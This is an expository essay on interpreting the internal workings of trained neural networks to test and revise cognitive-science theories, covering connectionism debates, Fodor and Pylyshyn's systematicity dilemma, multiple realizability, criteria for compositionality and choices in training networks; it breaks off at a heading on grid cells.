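# Interpreting trained neural networks to revise theories in cognitive science

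## Why look inside a trained network for a theory of the mind

Cognitive science studies how minds perceive, remember, reason and use language. One of its tools is the artificial neural network, a computer program made of many simple connected units that learns a task from examples. For a long time, researchers usually built these networks to show that a network could do something people do. Some researchers also work out how the trained network does the task, and ask whether what they find is a reason to change a theory of how people do it. Sam Whitman McGrath, Jacob Russin, Ellie Pavlick and Roman Feiman argued for this use of networks in a 2023 preprint, but the idea and some of the objections to it date back to around 1990.

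### What a network is and what training does

A unit in a network does very little. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. In symbols,

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights on the connections, f is the activation function and a is the unit's activation. Suppose three inputs of 1, 0 and 1 arrive over connections with weights 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3. The sum is 0.8. A common choice of f, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns this into about 0.69, and the unit passes that number on. Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, liken it to the firing rate of an idealised neuron.

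The units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the stimulus, such as the pixels of a photograph, and the output layer gives the response, such as the name of an object. One or more layers of hidden units are between them, and a network with more than one hidden layer is called deep. The network's response depends on its weights. These start as small random numbers, so a new network's answers are no better than guesses.

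Training changes the weights. In the commonest form, supervised learning, the program presents an example, compares the network's output with the desired output and expresses the difference as a single number, the error E. It then works out, for every weight, how E would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers E:

change in w = −η · ∂E/∂w

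with η a small step size. Backpropagation is the standard efficient way of computing all those derivatives. After a great many rounds of this the error is small, the weights stop changing, and the network can do the task. There are other forms of training. Some networks learn from unlabelled data, for instance by predicting what comes next, and some learn from rewards.

*Interpreting the Internal Structure of a Connectionist Model* (Dawson and Zimmerman, 2003) describes the choices a network's designer makes in advance, including how to present the problem, what kind of units to use and how to connect them, which learning rule to use, and how many hidden units to include. With supervised learning, the designer also supplies the right answer to every training example, but nobody supplies a method for getting from the question to the answer. Hidden units stand for neither inputs nor outputs,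 so they are never "told" what their values should be, even during training, as Smolensky pointed out in *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). The network's learned solution is the way of doing the task that results from training and that the designer did not specify. It exists only as weights and activations, so anyone who wants to describe it in words has to work it out from those.

What we can learn from a network depends heavily on what it was trained to do. A task-trained network learns to do a task well, such as naming objects, judging depth or predicting the next word of a text, without being fitted to people's responses. A behaviour-fitted network learns to predict the choices that people or animals made in an experiment, including their mistakes. If a task-trained network makes the same odd errors as people, that is a discovery, because it wasn't trained to make them. If a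 behaviour-fitted network makes them, the training has worked, and the interesting question is how the network produces them.

Looking inside a trained network for a theory of the mind assumes only that the network may do a task in something like the way people do, not that people learn by backpropagation. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994) calls this the modest interpretation, on which training is only a convenient way of programming the network. On the developmentally realistic interpretation, training also resembles the way people learn. Stich thought the realistic interpretation hard to defend, because backpropagation is implausible both as psychology and as neurology, and he had some doubts about the modest one too.

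### Theories, constructs and levels

A psychological theory explains people's behaviour by positing internal states and processes, called psychological constructs. Nobody observes constructs directly; theorists infer them from behaviour.

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) discusses an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A language has ten names and ten predicates, and a speaker understands all hundred sentences that can be made from them. One theory is that the speaker has stored the meanings of the twenty words and a rule for combining them. The construct in this theory is a compositional system, which builds the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts. A rival theory is that the speaker has memorised each of the hundred sentences separately. Both theories fit everything the speaker has said so far.

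To distinguish a speaker who combines parts from one who has memorised a list, Evans introduced a new name in a single sentence. The speaker who combines parts should then understand the name with the other nine predicates, while the speaker with the memorised list has no way to. Russin and colleagues mention that one could also, in principle, look for the compositional structure in the speaker's internal states. This has mostly remained a theoretical possibility for human speakers, but researchers can read every internal state of an artificial network.

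The same example illustrates levels of analysis, a distinction that cognitive scientists usually credit to the vision scientist David Marr. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, lists the levels as computational, algorithmic and implementational. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves, in this case pairing each of a hundred sentences with its meaning. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to solve it, which is where the word-combiner and the list-memoriser differ. The implementational level concerns the physical medium, such as brain tissue or a silicon chip.

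Most disputes between psychological theories are about the algorithmic level, so a network's good performance does little to settle them. A network that gives the right answers has solved the same problem as a person, but it may have used quite different steps. Storrs and Kriegeskorte say of networks that describe pictures that doing well where humans do well is not strong evidence of similar computations inside.

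### Reversing the order of work

Psychologists who use computer models have traditionally started with a theory. They say what the mind computes, propose steps for computing it, then write a program that carries out those steps and check whether it behaves as people do. This approach works through Marr's levels from top to bottom. The psychologists understand how the finished program works because they wrote it.

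Connectionism, the movement that took up neural networks as models of the mind in the 1980s, upset this order. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (Clark, 1990) explains how in terms of competence models, which are abstract descriptions, such as grammars, of the structure of a solution to a problem. Classical cognitive science expected the processes in a person's head to depend on knowledge of the competence theory, even if the person could not state it. On the standard connectionist view, which Clark attributes to Smolensky, the grammar may describe an idealised part of what the network does, but the network does not do it by knowing the grammar. Clark also describes a "rogue" alternative, with two systems, or two aspects of one system, only one of which embodies the knowledge in the competence theory.

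The philosopher John Sutton described what this meant in practice in a chapter of *Perspectives on Cognitive Science* (edited by Peter Slezak, Terry Caelli and Richard Clark, 1995). The connectionist starts with little more than a task and a network with random weights, then trains the network. This produces a working system that nobody can yet describe except as a long list of numbers. Explanation starts only after training, and it works back up the levels. The researcher may damage parts of the network to see what goes wrong, or use cluster analysis, which involves averaging the hidden activations for each class of input and seeing which averages lie close together. Sutton quotes Andy Clark's name for this approach, "Marr-through-the-looking-glass".

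Clark saw an advantage in training a network first and drawing the theory from it afterwards. A theorist who writes the steps down first will tend to write steps that look like conscious, sentence-like thought, since that is the only kind of thinking people can watch themselves do. Training lets the task organise the system, so the result may reflect that tendency less. Clark went further in a later essay, *Dealing in Futures*, arguing that making a symbolic competence theory both the starting point and the core of explanation rests on illegitimate assumptions.

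Sutton agreed with most of this but disagreed about what makes a high-level description of a network legitimate. Clark held that the description need only be interesting and useful, whether or not it reduces to anything in the machinery. Sutton thought it should also have at least a weak reductive link to what causes the behaviour. Sutton seems to be right, at least for anyone who hopes to revise a psychological theory. A researcher can describe almost any successful network as if it followed rules, but the description is evidence for the rules only if something in the network implements them.

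### Is the network a theory?

A network can learn to read words aloud and make some of the errors that people make. McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that such a network is neither a theory of reading nor a simulation of a theory, though it may help somebody develop one. The network's builder usually cannot say how it works, and a theory that its author cannot state explains nothing. McCloskey suggested treating a network more like an animal model. A biologist can develop a theory of human memory by studying a sea slug, a simpler system that may share some features with the human one and that allows experiments nobody could do on people.

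Seidenberg (1993) answered this objection in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*. He granted that a network can be merely a tool for implementing an existing theory, but argued that connectionism also offers a small set of general principles that apply across many domains and can be used in explanations. Goldsmith (1998) made the same kind of argument against a later sceptic, Christopher Green, saying that Green wanted networks to provide a theory that was "descriptive" in Seidenberg's sense, a systematic summary of the phenomena, whereas connectionists wanted an explanatory one. This is a fair defence of connectionism as a research programme but a weaker defence of any particular network, because two networks that obey the same general principles can still solve a task in different ways, and a psychologist cannot tell from the principles alone which way a given network found.

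McCloskey's demand therefore still applied, and meeting it required analyzing how a trained network works inside. In the early 1990s, some researchers seriously doubted that anyone could do this. Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* collects some of the more pessimistic remarks, including Mozer and Smolensky's comparison of the inside of a network to "a big pile of goo".

### An early network that researchers could read

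In 1995, Berkeley and colleagues published a method for interpreting the inside of a trained network, and tried it on a network that classified logical arguments. The network had fourteen input units, ten hidden units and three output units. Its training set was 576 short arguments, each with two premises and a conclusion, and it had to identify each argument's type and whether it was valid.

After training, the researchers froze the weights, ran all 576 arguments through the network again and recorded the activation of every hidden unit. For each unit, they plotted the 576 values as dots along a line. The dots often fell into separate bands, and the researchers then looked for what the arguments within a band had in common. Hidden unit 8 was the clearest, with three bands of 192 arguments each, at average activations of 0.03, 0.11 and 0.82. The connective was "or" in every argument in the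 lowest band, "if … then" in every argument in the middle band and "not both … and" in every argument in the top band. Other units were less clear. In hidden unit 3, 456 of the arguments sat in one band at about zero and shared no definite feature. The method also relies on an unusual kind of unit, which has a bell-shaped activation function instead of the S-shaped one.

The most striking result concerned modus ponens, the inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Every valid example put the ten hidden units into the same combination of bands. When Berkeley and colleagues translated those bands back into features of the arguments, they got a rule very like the textbook one. The network was insensitive to one textbook condition, that "B" must have a "not" in both the premise and the conclusion, or in neither. Berkeley attributes this to the restricted training set, which never made the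 condition necessary.

In *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations*, Dawson, Medler and Berkeley (1997) concluded from applying this method that the inside of a network can look very classical, with something like the rules and symbols that connectionists had hoped to do without. (PDP, for parallel distributed processing, is another name for connectionism.) They also concluded that interpreting the network can still yield a cognitive theory that nobody can dismiss as a mere implementation.

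That phrase comes from a dilemma that Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, traces to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, among others, in 1988. The dilemma is that a network without representations built from reusable parts cannot account for the systematic character of human thought, while a network with them only shows how a system of symbols and rules could run on neural hardware. The second kind of network would be a mere implementation of a theory that somebody had already stated in full, so it would teach us nothing new at the psychological level.

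The logic network supports the first of the two conclusions better than the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted about what was found, that a network that succeeds at logic uses a rule that nearly matches the textbook, though it matters somewhat that nobody put the rule there. The one substantial departure from the textbook looks like an accident of the training set, so it is a poor reason to propose that people overlook a "not" in an argument's conclusion. The work did establish that researchers can look inside a trained network, state its solution and compare it line by line with an existing theory, as McCloskey had asked.

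Ten hidden units are few enough to inspect one at a time, but the vision networks that Storrs and Kriegeskorte describe typically have ten or more hidden layers and over a million units. The field has grown too. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023) surveys work that uses large networks as models of the brain and behaviour in vision, hearing, language, memory and motor control. Larger networks are harder to interpret, but researchers still have the advantage that McCloskey saw. They can record from every unit, stop and restart the network, damage any part and restore it, or retrain the network from scratch on different experience, and they can test it for as long as they like without fatigue affecting the results.

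A researcher first chooses the psychological theory to test and specifies which findings from a network would count for or against it. They next choose the network and how to train it, since both choices limit which solutions the network can find and how relevant those solutions could be to people. Once the network can do the task, they look for the information its internal activity carries, then interfere with that activity to learn whether the network uses the information or merely contains it. They then translate the network's solution from weights and activations into terms that a psychologist could compare with the original theory. If the solution and the theory differ, the researcher works out where they predict different behaviour and tests those predictions on people.

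## Deciding beforehand what the network could teach

Some cognitive scientists think the success of neural networks at human tasks has made older psychological theories of those tasks obsolete, while others think it has no bearing on those theories. Both groups reach their conclusions without looking inside a network, and either conclusion gives researchers little reason to do so.

McGrath, Russin and colleagues (2024), in *How Can Deep Neural Networks Inform Theory in Psychological Science?*, traced the two verdicts to one assumption, that nobody can describe the inner workings of a deep network in psychological terms. Enthusiasts infer that networks do without the traditional constructs of psychology and linguistics, so a science of the mind can too, while sceptics infer that psychologists have nothing to learn from networks. McGrath and colleagues then reviewed recent studies in which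 researchers did give such descriptions. If even some of them are right, the assumption is false and both inferences fail. It would still be an open question whether the descriptions also fit people.

*Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, a preprint from May 2026, gives a different reason for rejecting the claim that neural networks are inscrutable. It argues that engineers know the mechanism because they designed and built it, and that they also know what function they trained each network to approximate. This knowledge covers only the top and bottom of Marr's three levels, not the representations and steps in between.

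*Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) develops the philosophical side of the argument at length, starting with an objection from 1988 that sceptics still use.

### The 1988 dilemma

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this kind of regularity systematicity and explained it by a language of thought, a system of mental symbols that combine by rules, much as words combine into sentences. On their account, the two thoughts have the same parts combined by the same rules, so a mind that can build one can build the other.

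In the dilemma about mere implementation, a network either lacks structured representations and can't explain systematicity, or has them and merely implements a language of thought.

The second half of the dilemma depends on separating claims about thinking from claims about machinery. Fodor and Pylyshyn's test was to ask whether the circuits of an ordinary computer share a supposed advantage of networks. Connectionists had argued that neurons are too slow for the brain to get through a long series of steps, so mental processes must run in parallel. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the circuits of a VAX, a common computer of the time, are also massively parallel, since every access to memory sends pulses through a significant fraction of its registers, yet most programs on it run one step at a time. Parallel hardware therefore doesn't show that thinking is parallel. They treated networks'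 resistance to damage in the same way, and concluded that connectionism made most sense as a theory of how a classical symbol system might run in a brain.

The test works well against arguments from what all networks have in common, but it has much less force against findings about what one trained network represents. Fodor and Pylyshyn counted any level at which a system's states encode properties of the world as a cognitive level. If a researcher finds that a pattern of hidden activity encodes the subject of a sentence, and works out what the network does with that pattern, the finding is about cognition by Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition.

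Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected to an assumption behind the dilemma. Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed that connectionists avoid structured representations, but many connectionists had tried to build them into networks, so structure couldn't be the two sides' main disagreement.

### What multiple realizability implies

People who think psychologists can ignore implementation usually appeal to multiple realizability, the thesis that the same psychological state can occur in physically different systems. The philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced it in the 1960s, when computers had made it natural to think of mental states as software and the brain as hardware. If the same software could run on silicon, the details of the hardware seem irrelevant to psychology.

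McGrath and Russin argue that people draw two conclusions from this thesis, and that only the first follows. The first is what they call ontological autonomy. If beliefs can occur in both neurons and silicon, then having a belief isn't the same as being in a certain type of brain state, and psychologists have a subject matter of their own. The second is methodological autonomy, the claim that psychologists can and must study the mind without studying whatever realises it. This doesn't follow, because the number of ways something could be built doesn't affect what people can learn from examining one example.

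They illustrate this with a chess analogy from the four-author paper. People play chess with wooden pieces, on computer screens, or with coconuts in the sand. A piece is a pawn because of its starting position and legal moves, not its physical properties, so pawns have ontological autonomy. Someone studying pawn strategy can also ignore what the pieces are made of, but only because they already know the rules. A stranger who had to work out the rules by watching would benefit from looking at the pieces. In an ordinary set, the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they move the same way. Coconuts wouldn't provide this clue, but it is still a good one in a wooden set. Psychologists are in the stranger's position because they don't already know the rules of the mind.

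The chess analogy shows that implementation can be informative, but it makes interpreting a network look easier than it is. Pawns look alike because someone made them for players to recognise, whereas nobody designs hidden units for psychologists to identify. Only experiments can show whether a given network is more like the wooden set or the coconuts, and McGrath and Russin accept that some implementations may be inscrutable. Psychologists also want to understand the realisation in the human brain, and a network is a different one. Studying it helps only if it realises the same process, which multiple realizability allows but doesn't establish.

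Critics of multiple realizability have also made the faulty step from it to a conclusion about method. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that if mental states were multiply realized, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology. Since neuroscience has plainly been relevant, they concluded that mental states aren't multiply realized. McGrath and Russin accept their evidence, which includes cases where knowledge of the brain suggested new hypotheses about vision, but reject the first premise. A person can learn about the mind from the brain and still think that something without a brain could have a mind. McGrath and Russin add that rejecting this premise doesn't oblige psychologists to study networks, since there could be other reasons to work strictly from the top down.

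### Two senses of "implementation"

In the strict sense of "implementation", a theorist first specifies a computation completely. A physical system implements it if the system's states correspond to those in the specification and follow one another as the specification requires. Chess fits this sense, because anyone who changes how the pawns move is playing a different game. A network that implemented a psychological theory in this sense would be a mere implementation.

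Psychologists rarely have a theory as complete as that. McGrath and Russin point out that constructs such as compositionality, cognitive control and executive function are underspecified. When modellers say that a network implements one of these, they mean, more loosely, that something in the network fits the construct's outline. The network may fill in the missing details in a way that no theorist expected.

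McGrath and Russin think that Fodor and Pylyshyn shift from a loose sense of "implement" to a strict one. We can easily grant that a successful network implements a language of thought in the loose sense, and we can safely call it a mere implementation if it does so in the strict sense. The argument works only if both claims are true in the same sense.

Lormand's *Connectionist Languages of Thought* reads Fodor and Pylyshyn more charitably. Lormand distinguishes whether a network implements some language of thought from whether it implements a particular version that somebody already had in mind, and takes Fodor and Pylyshyn to claim only that any plausible network will probably implement some language of thought. Fodor had no special stake in the particular versions, since he had been a harsh critic of the traditional models in cognitive science. This reading clears Fodor and Pylyshyn of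 confusion, but they can no longer say that a network "merely" implements a language of thought. Lormand thinks some of the most interesting connectionist models are new languages of thought, and a psychologist would certainly want to know about a new one.

### Signs of a construct, or the construct itself

If a construct is an outline, the researcher has to decide how to use the items in it. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, give a fairly detailed outline of a language of thought, with six properties:

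- **Discrete constituents:** representations have separable parts, so a thinker can drop "square" from "pink square object" and keep the rest.
- **Role-filler independence:** a part keeps its identity in every role, so "John" is the same symbol whether John loves or is loved.
- **Predicate–argument structure:** predicates apply to arguments to form representations that can be true or false.
- **Logical operators:** there are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
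- **Inferential promiscuity:** the system uses its representations for inference automatically, without help from a spoken language.
- **Abstract content:** a symbol can stand for bottles in general without specifying a shape or colour.

They think that many, perhaps all, of these properties are not strictly necessary for a language of thought. They claim that the properties tend to occur together, and that this clustering is evidence for the hypothesis.

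McGrath, Russin and colleagues (2023) distinguished two readings of these properties in *Properties of LoTs*, a commentary on that article. On the diagnostic reading, the properties are evidence of an underlying mechanism that makes them occur together, as footprints are evidence of a bear. A network could then have all six properties and still have no language of thought, if something else had produced them. On the constitutive reading, the properties are what a language of thought consists of, so any system has one to the extent that it has them, however it acquired them.

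McGrath and colleagues find both readings in the target article. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues mostly treat deep networks as rivals to a language of thought, which suits the diagnostic reading. But they also allow that a network might implement one, and offer the six properties as a target for building such a network, which suits the constitutive reading. McGrath and colleagues argue that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues can't hold both readings.

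Each reading has a drawback. Someone who chooses the diagnostic reading has to say what the underlying mechanism is and how often it should make the properties occur together. Chance is the wrong baseline, because some of the properties require others. Predicates and arguments, for instance, need discrete parts. Alex Madva made the same complaint in another commentary on Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, arguing that if one property requires a second, predicting the second wherever the first appears is trivial. Someone who chooses the constitutive reading avoids these problems but gives up a favourite argument against networks. If a current network lacks one of the properties, that shows only that this network has no language of thought, and a later network might still have one.

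McGrath and colleagues suggested that the choice may depend on whether networks need additional rule-like machinery to match human abilities. Needing it would support the diagnostic reading; otherwise, the constitutive reading gains support. Millière describes a standard network, with no explicit rules for composition, that matched people's accuracy and errors in an experiment on recombining familiar elements. This result favours the constitutive reading, but only for one controlled task.

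### Elimination, mere implementation and informative implementation

Enthusiasts expect a successful network to eliminate the old constructs. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), for example, Piantadosi argued that language models, which learn by predicting text, have "subverted and bypassed" the whole framework of generative linguistics, including its principles, structures and processes. That tradition, founded by Noam Chomsky, explains people's command of language by an abstract grammar that is partly inborn. Piantadosi also argued that the models undermine nearly every strong claim that language is innate.

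But in the same abstract, Piantadosi describes language models as implementing genuine theories of language, with representations of syntax and meaning. When the work appeared as a book chapter in 2024, its abstract linked the models to approaches based on graded computation and memorised constructions. So he proposes to eliminate one school's account of syntax while keeping syntax itself. Fodor and Pylyshyn had used the word "eliminativist" for the much more drastic view that psychology can dispense with representation altogether, and they counted connectionists among the believers in representation. Anyone who expects a network to eliminate something should therefore specify which construct they mean.

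Several linguists replied to Piantadosi. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, stressed that children become fluent after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than the models receive. Katzir (2023) responded to the proposal that models such as GPT-3 can serve as serious theories of human language. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, called Piantadosi's dismissal "ruthless, but generative linguists deserve it". He partly supported it on the evidence against the poverty of the stimulus, the argument that children hear too little to learn their grammar from experience alone, and on the notion of simplicity in Minimalism, the current form of Chomsky's programme.

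The amount of training data matters a great deal to how people could have acquired a grammar, but we can't determine from it whether a trained model contains a grammar, or whether that grammar resembles the one linguists proposed. A researcher could find the kind of grammar Chomsky described in a model that learned it very differently from how he proposed people do.

Sceptics in Fodor and Pylyshyn's tradition would expect that network merely to implement the theory, and would count this in the theory's favour. McGrath and Russin partly agree. A network with enough units can approximate any function, including one that a symbolic theory specifies, so a model might well succeed because it realises constructs that psychologists already had. If a language model writes grammatical sentences using compositional syntax, its success confirms decades of work on syntax. Discarding the constructs because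 the system that uses them is a network would be a mistake.

McGrath and Russin hope for an informative implementation. The network would contain something that fits the outline of the construct, and its details would answer questions the theory had left open or answered wrongly. For syntax, they ask which operations the network uses and what kind of compositionality it has. They also ask whether training alone can produce that compositionality or the designer has to build in a bias towards it.

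### What to write down, with compositionality as the example

Researchers can easily claim any of these results after the fact, since enthusiasts will notice what is unfamiliar in a network and sceptics what is familiar. The remedy is to commit to criteria before examining the network. Compositionality is a good construct to try this on, because both sides care about it and it is vaguer than it sounds.

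The researcher first has to state compositionality as a claim about processing. Russin and colleagues explain that it began as a principle for logicians. Rudolf Carnap, who gave it an explicit formulation, used it to design artificial languages, not to model ordinary speakers. It became a psychological hypothesis only later, after Chomsky began treating formal theories as accounts of what speakers know. A language can have a compositional description that none of its speakers uses, so the hypothesis should be "The network works out the meaning of a new sentence from stored meanings of its words" rather than "The network's outputs obey a compositional grammar."

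The next step is a test of behaviour, such as Evans's test with a new name. The pass mark should be based on how the people being modelled perform. Jean-Rémy Hochmann, in a commentary on Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, describes infants who could recognise the relation "same" in new examples, but only for up to four identical items. He infers that they have no separate symbol for "same" and instead repeat a symbol for an object. A network with a separate symbol for every relation would therefore be a poor model of those infants, even if it were a good model of adults.

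The researcher then has to say what should be inside the network, and people can mean different things by a word such as "compositional". Suppose a network stores "John" as the pair of numbers (2, 1), the role of lover as (2, 3) and the role of beloved as (3, 2). It could join a name to a role by taking their tensor product, which multiplies each number in one by each number in the other. John as lover is then (4, 6, 2, 3), and John as beloved is (6, 4, 3, 2). Neither result contains the original pair (2, 1), though anyone who knows the numbers for the role can recover it by division. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say that networks of this kind simulate compositionality but lack role-filler independence, because the original elements do not keep their identity. A theorist who asks only that the parts determine the whole in a regular way could call the same network compositional. Unless each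 side states its criterion in advance, both can claim that the finding supports their view.

It also helps to check what the theory's supporters think it requires. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a classical machine must explicitly represent the structure of each sentence it processes. Its rules don't have to be written down, because its whole program can be wired in, though people often assume that a classical theory needs explicitly stored rules. So showing that a network never represents how the words of a sentence group together would be some evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn, but searching it for stored rules of grammar and finding none would not.

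With these decisions made, the possible results for compositionality could look like this:

| Result | What the researcher finds in the network | Consequence for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | It handles new combinations as people do, and a well-tested description of how it does so mentions no reusable word meanings and no procedure for combining them | The behaviour does not require a compositional system, and the alternative becomes a hypothesis about people |
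| Mere implementation | It has the parts and the combining steps that the theory specified, and these account for its behaviour | The theory gains support but does not change |
| Informative implementation | It has reusable parts and combines them, but differs on a point that the theory left open or got wrong | The theory gains a specific revision to test in people |
| No verdict | It fails the test of behaviour, or no description of its solution survives testing | None |

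The table includes the last row because it is easy to mistake for the first. The enthusiasts whom McGrath and colleagues criticise don't see the old constructs in networks and conclude that the networks lack them. Eliminating a construct requires an account of what the network does instead.

The mere-implementation row is also more demanding than it seems, because the theorist must supply a list of steps specific enough for a network to match or fail to match. For most constructs, no such list exists. A theorist who can't supply one may still be right that the network is compositional, but has no grounds for saying that psychologists can learn nothing from it.

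### A revised theory or a rival one?

Millière would dispute the label on the informative row. On this view, a network that departs from the classical theory is a competing account of cognition, so calling it an implementation gives the theory undeserved credit. Millière's example is the way some trained networks assign values to variables, which is "fuzzy" because roles and fillers are only partly independent. The representations have parts, but in Millière's view, counting them as a language of thought would trivialise the idea. Its defenders need to make specific claims about how representations combine. Networks may turn out to violate those claims, and it would then be hard to maintain that the networks merely implement the theory.

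McGrath and Russin reply that they see no harm in using "implementation" loosely, as long as nobody takes the word as a reason to ignore networks. This is largely a disagreement about a word, since both sides think theorists can learn from the network. But Millière is right that the loose sense is dangerous, because a supporter of compositionality could then count nearly any network with structured representations as a success, and no finding could be evidence against the construct. The supporter can avoid this by saying beforehand how far a network may depart from the theory and still count as a version of it. For example, the fuzzy network is a rival to the theory if the independence of role and filler is essential, and a revision of it if that independence is an idealisation that can be relaxed.

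There is some reason to think the fuzzy version may describe people. Millière notes that people and language models both reason more accurately when the content of a problem is familiar and plausible. We would expect this if the mind only partly separates form from content, but not if it applied rules to form alone. A classical theorist could reply that familiar content helps in some other way, since Fodor and Pylyshyn held that behaviour always results from several interacting causes, of which symbol manipulation is only one. Both explanations are reasonable. To distinguish them, the classical theorist would have to say which other cause is responsible and when its effect should disappear.

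### The "bitter lesson"

At the end of their paper, McGrath and Russin consider the claim that psychologists can't do without networks, which is stronger than the claim that networks can inform psychology. The argument rests on a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. His "bitter lesson" from the history of artificial intelligence is that researchers make more progress by giving general methods more computing power than by programming in their own ideas about thinking. In his words, "building in how we think we think does not work". If the mind is as complex as this suggests, theories that people devise by reflection may be too simple and brittle to describe it, and a cognitive science that works only from the top down will fail.

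McGrath and Russin present this as speculation and raise a strong objection to it themselves. Building a system that has an ability is different from explaining that ability. An idealised grammar might be useless to an engineer and still be the short, intelligible description that makes sense of what people do, and adding computing power isn't enough to produce such a description. A researcher who examines the inside of a trained network also depends on such descriptions. The idea of looking for word meanings and a way of combining them came from logicians and linguists who worked from the top down, and without it the researcher would have only the network's numbers.

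## Choosing and training the network

Once researchers have defined compositionality, or any other construct, they need a network to look for it in. Doerig and colleagues list four things modellers choose: the objective, the training data, the learning rule and the architecture. Any of these can decide the result in advance. If one of them guarantees that the construct will appear, perhaps without the designer noticing, then finding it in the network is no evidence about the task, let alone about people.

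### The right answer or people's answers

The objective is what training pushes the network to get right, so choosing it means choosing between a task-trained and a behaviour-fitted network. Behaviour-fitted networks predict behaviour well. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, adjusted fourteen language models to predict people's choices in Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. They don't regard the resulting models as theories, because the models don't specify a mechanism. A theorist can use them to estimate how much of the behaviour is predictable, and so how much a theory still has to explain. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, also prefer models that start from a theory, though they allow that fitted ones may help in designing experiments.

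A human-like error in a task-trained network is a real discovery, but the researcher has to guess which task the mind is solving. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) explains why this guess is hard to check. Several objectives can lead to the same solution, so a match between network and brain doesn't identify the brain's objective. One objective can also have several solutions, so even a network trained on the right task may learn a different solution from the brain's.

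### Size and architecture

A researcher who trains a small network controls everything that goes into it and can retrain it thousands of times, but the network does only one thing. Large pretrained models do many things, including some that nobody trained them to do. Carvalho and Lampinen give the example of language models, which are trained only to predict the next word but pick up modular arithmetic and can learn a new task from a few examples. A single-task network is therefore poorly suited to studying a construct that is supposed to operate across many tasks, such as working memory.

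Outsiders can't retrain a large commercial model, and often can't see inside it. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) points to open projects that release both the model and snapshots saved during training, which solves part of this problem.

The size of a pretrained model matters more for predicting behaviour in unfamiliar experiments than in familiar ones. Oh and Gobet compared eight of their models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion adjustable weights. On new participants in familiar experiments, the models' average prediction error ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537. On eighteen experiments from outside the training set, it ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest model in each family did best. For one well-studied laboratory task, a small model therefore predicts behaviour almost as well as a large one, and its internal workings are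 easier to examine.

Architecture rules out some solutions before training starts. Carvalho and Lampinen describe work by Dobs and colleagues, who trained a general vision network to recognise both objects and faces. The network had no special part for faces but developed a specialisation for them anyway. The face region in the human brain might therefore also develop through learning rather than being innate, though the experiment doesn't prove this. It could not have revealed the possibility if the designers had built in a face module. On the other hand, a designer who builds in nothing leaves the network free to find solutions that no brain would use. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect a network's individual units to behave like individual neurons unless the designer adds biological constraints.

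### Giving the network what people get

Modellers usually gave older models their own summary of the stimulus. The designers of the 1995 logic network, for example, decided in advance which features of an argument mattered. Frank and Goodman, in *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence*, think current models differ mainly in being stimulus-computable, which means they can work on much the same pictures, sounds or sentences that people receive. They recommend training such models on roughly as much data as a person receives and then testing them with careful experiments.

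Researchers long disagreed about whether damage to the medial temporal lobe, a region best known for memory, impairs people on "oddity" tasks, in which they pick out the object that differs from the others in a set. Some reported impairment on "complex" sets, while others found none. According to Carvalho and Lampinen, Bonnen and colleagues ran the original images from these experiments through pretrained vision networks. People needed the medial temporal lobe for the sets where a network's internal representation wasn't enough to pick out the odd object, but not for the others. The sets that experimenters had called complex included both kinds. Researchers had been using the same word for different things, and a model that took a hand-coded "complexity" value as its input would have had the same ambiguity.

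Carvalho and Lampinen want tasks, as well as stimuli, to be more natural. They suggest widening the range of an existing experiment, for instance from a few object categories to the many that people meet in daily life, or adding factors that might interact with the construct. They suggest this partly because very simple tasks often fail to distinguish theories. They cite work by Anne Collins on learning from reward. When people learn about only two or three objects at a time, a standard reinforcement-learning process predicts the same behaviour as a combination of working memory and simple association. The predictions differ when people learn about a handful of objects.

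The other reason is that networks learn different things from richer experience. Hill and colleagues trained two networks to connect instructions with scenes. One acted in a simulated world and the other classified screenshots from that world. Both learned from the same instructions and were tested on understanding new combinations of familiar words. The network that acted scored perfectly and the classifier did substantially worse. Anyone who had trained only the classifier might have wrongly concluded that such networks can't recombine words, because its poorer performance was caused by how it was trained.

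So many things vary at once in natural data that the researcher may not know which of them produced the result. Carvalho and Lampinen propose extending simple experiments rather than abandoning them, which seems right. A theory that holds for two objects but fails for ten is not a general theory of learning, but the two-object experiment may still be the best way to find out why it fails.

### Grid cells

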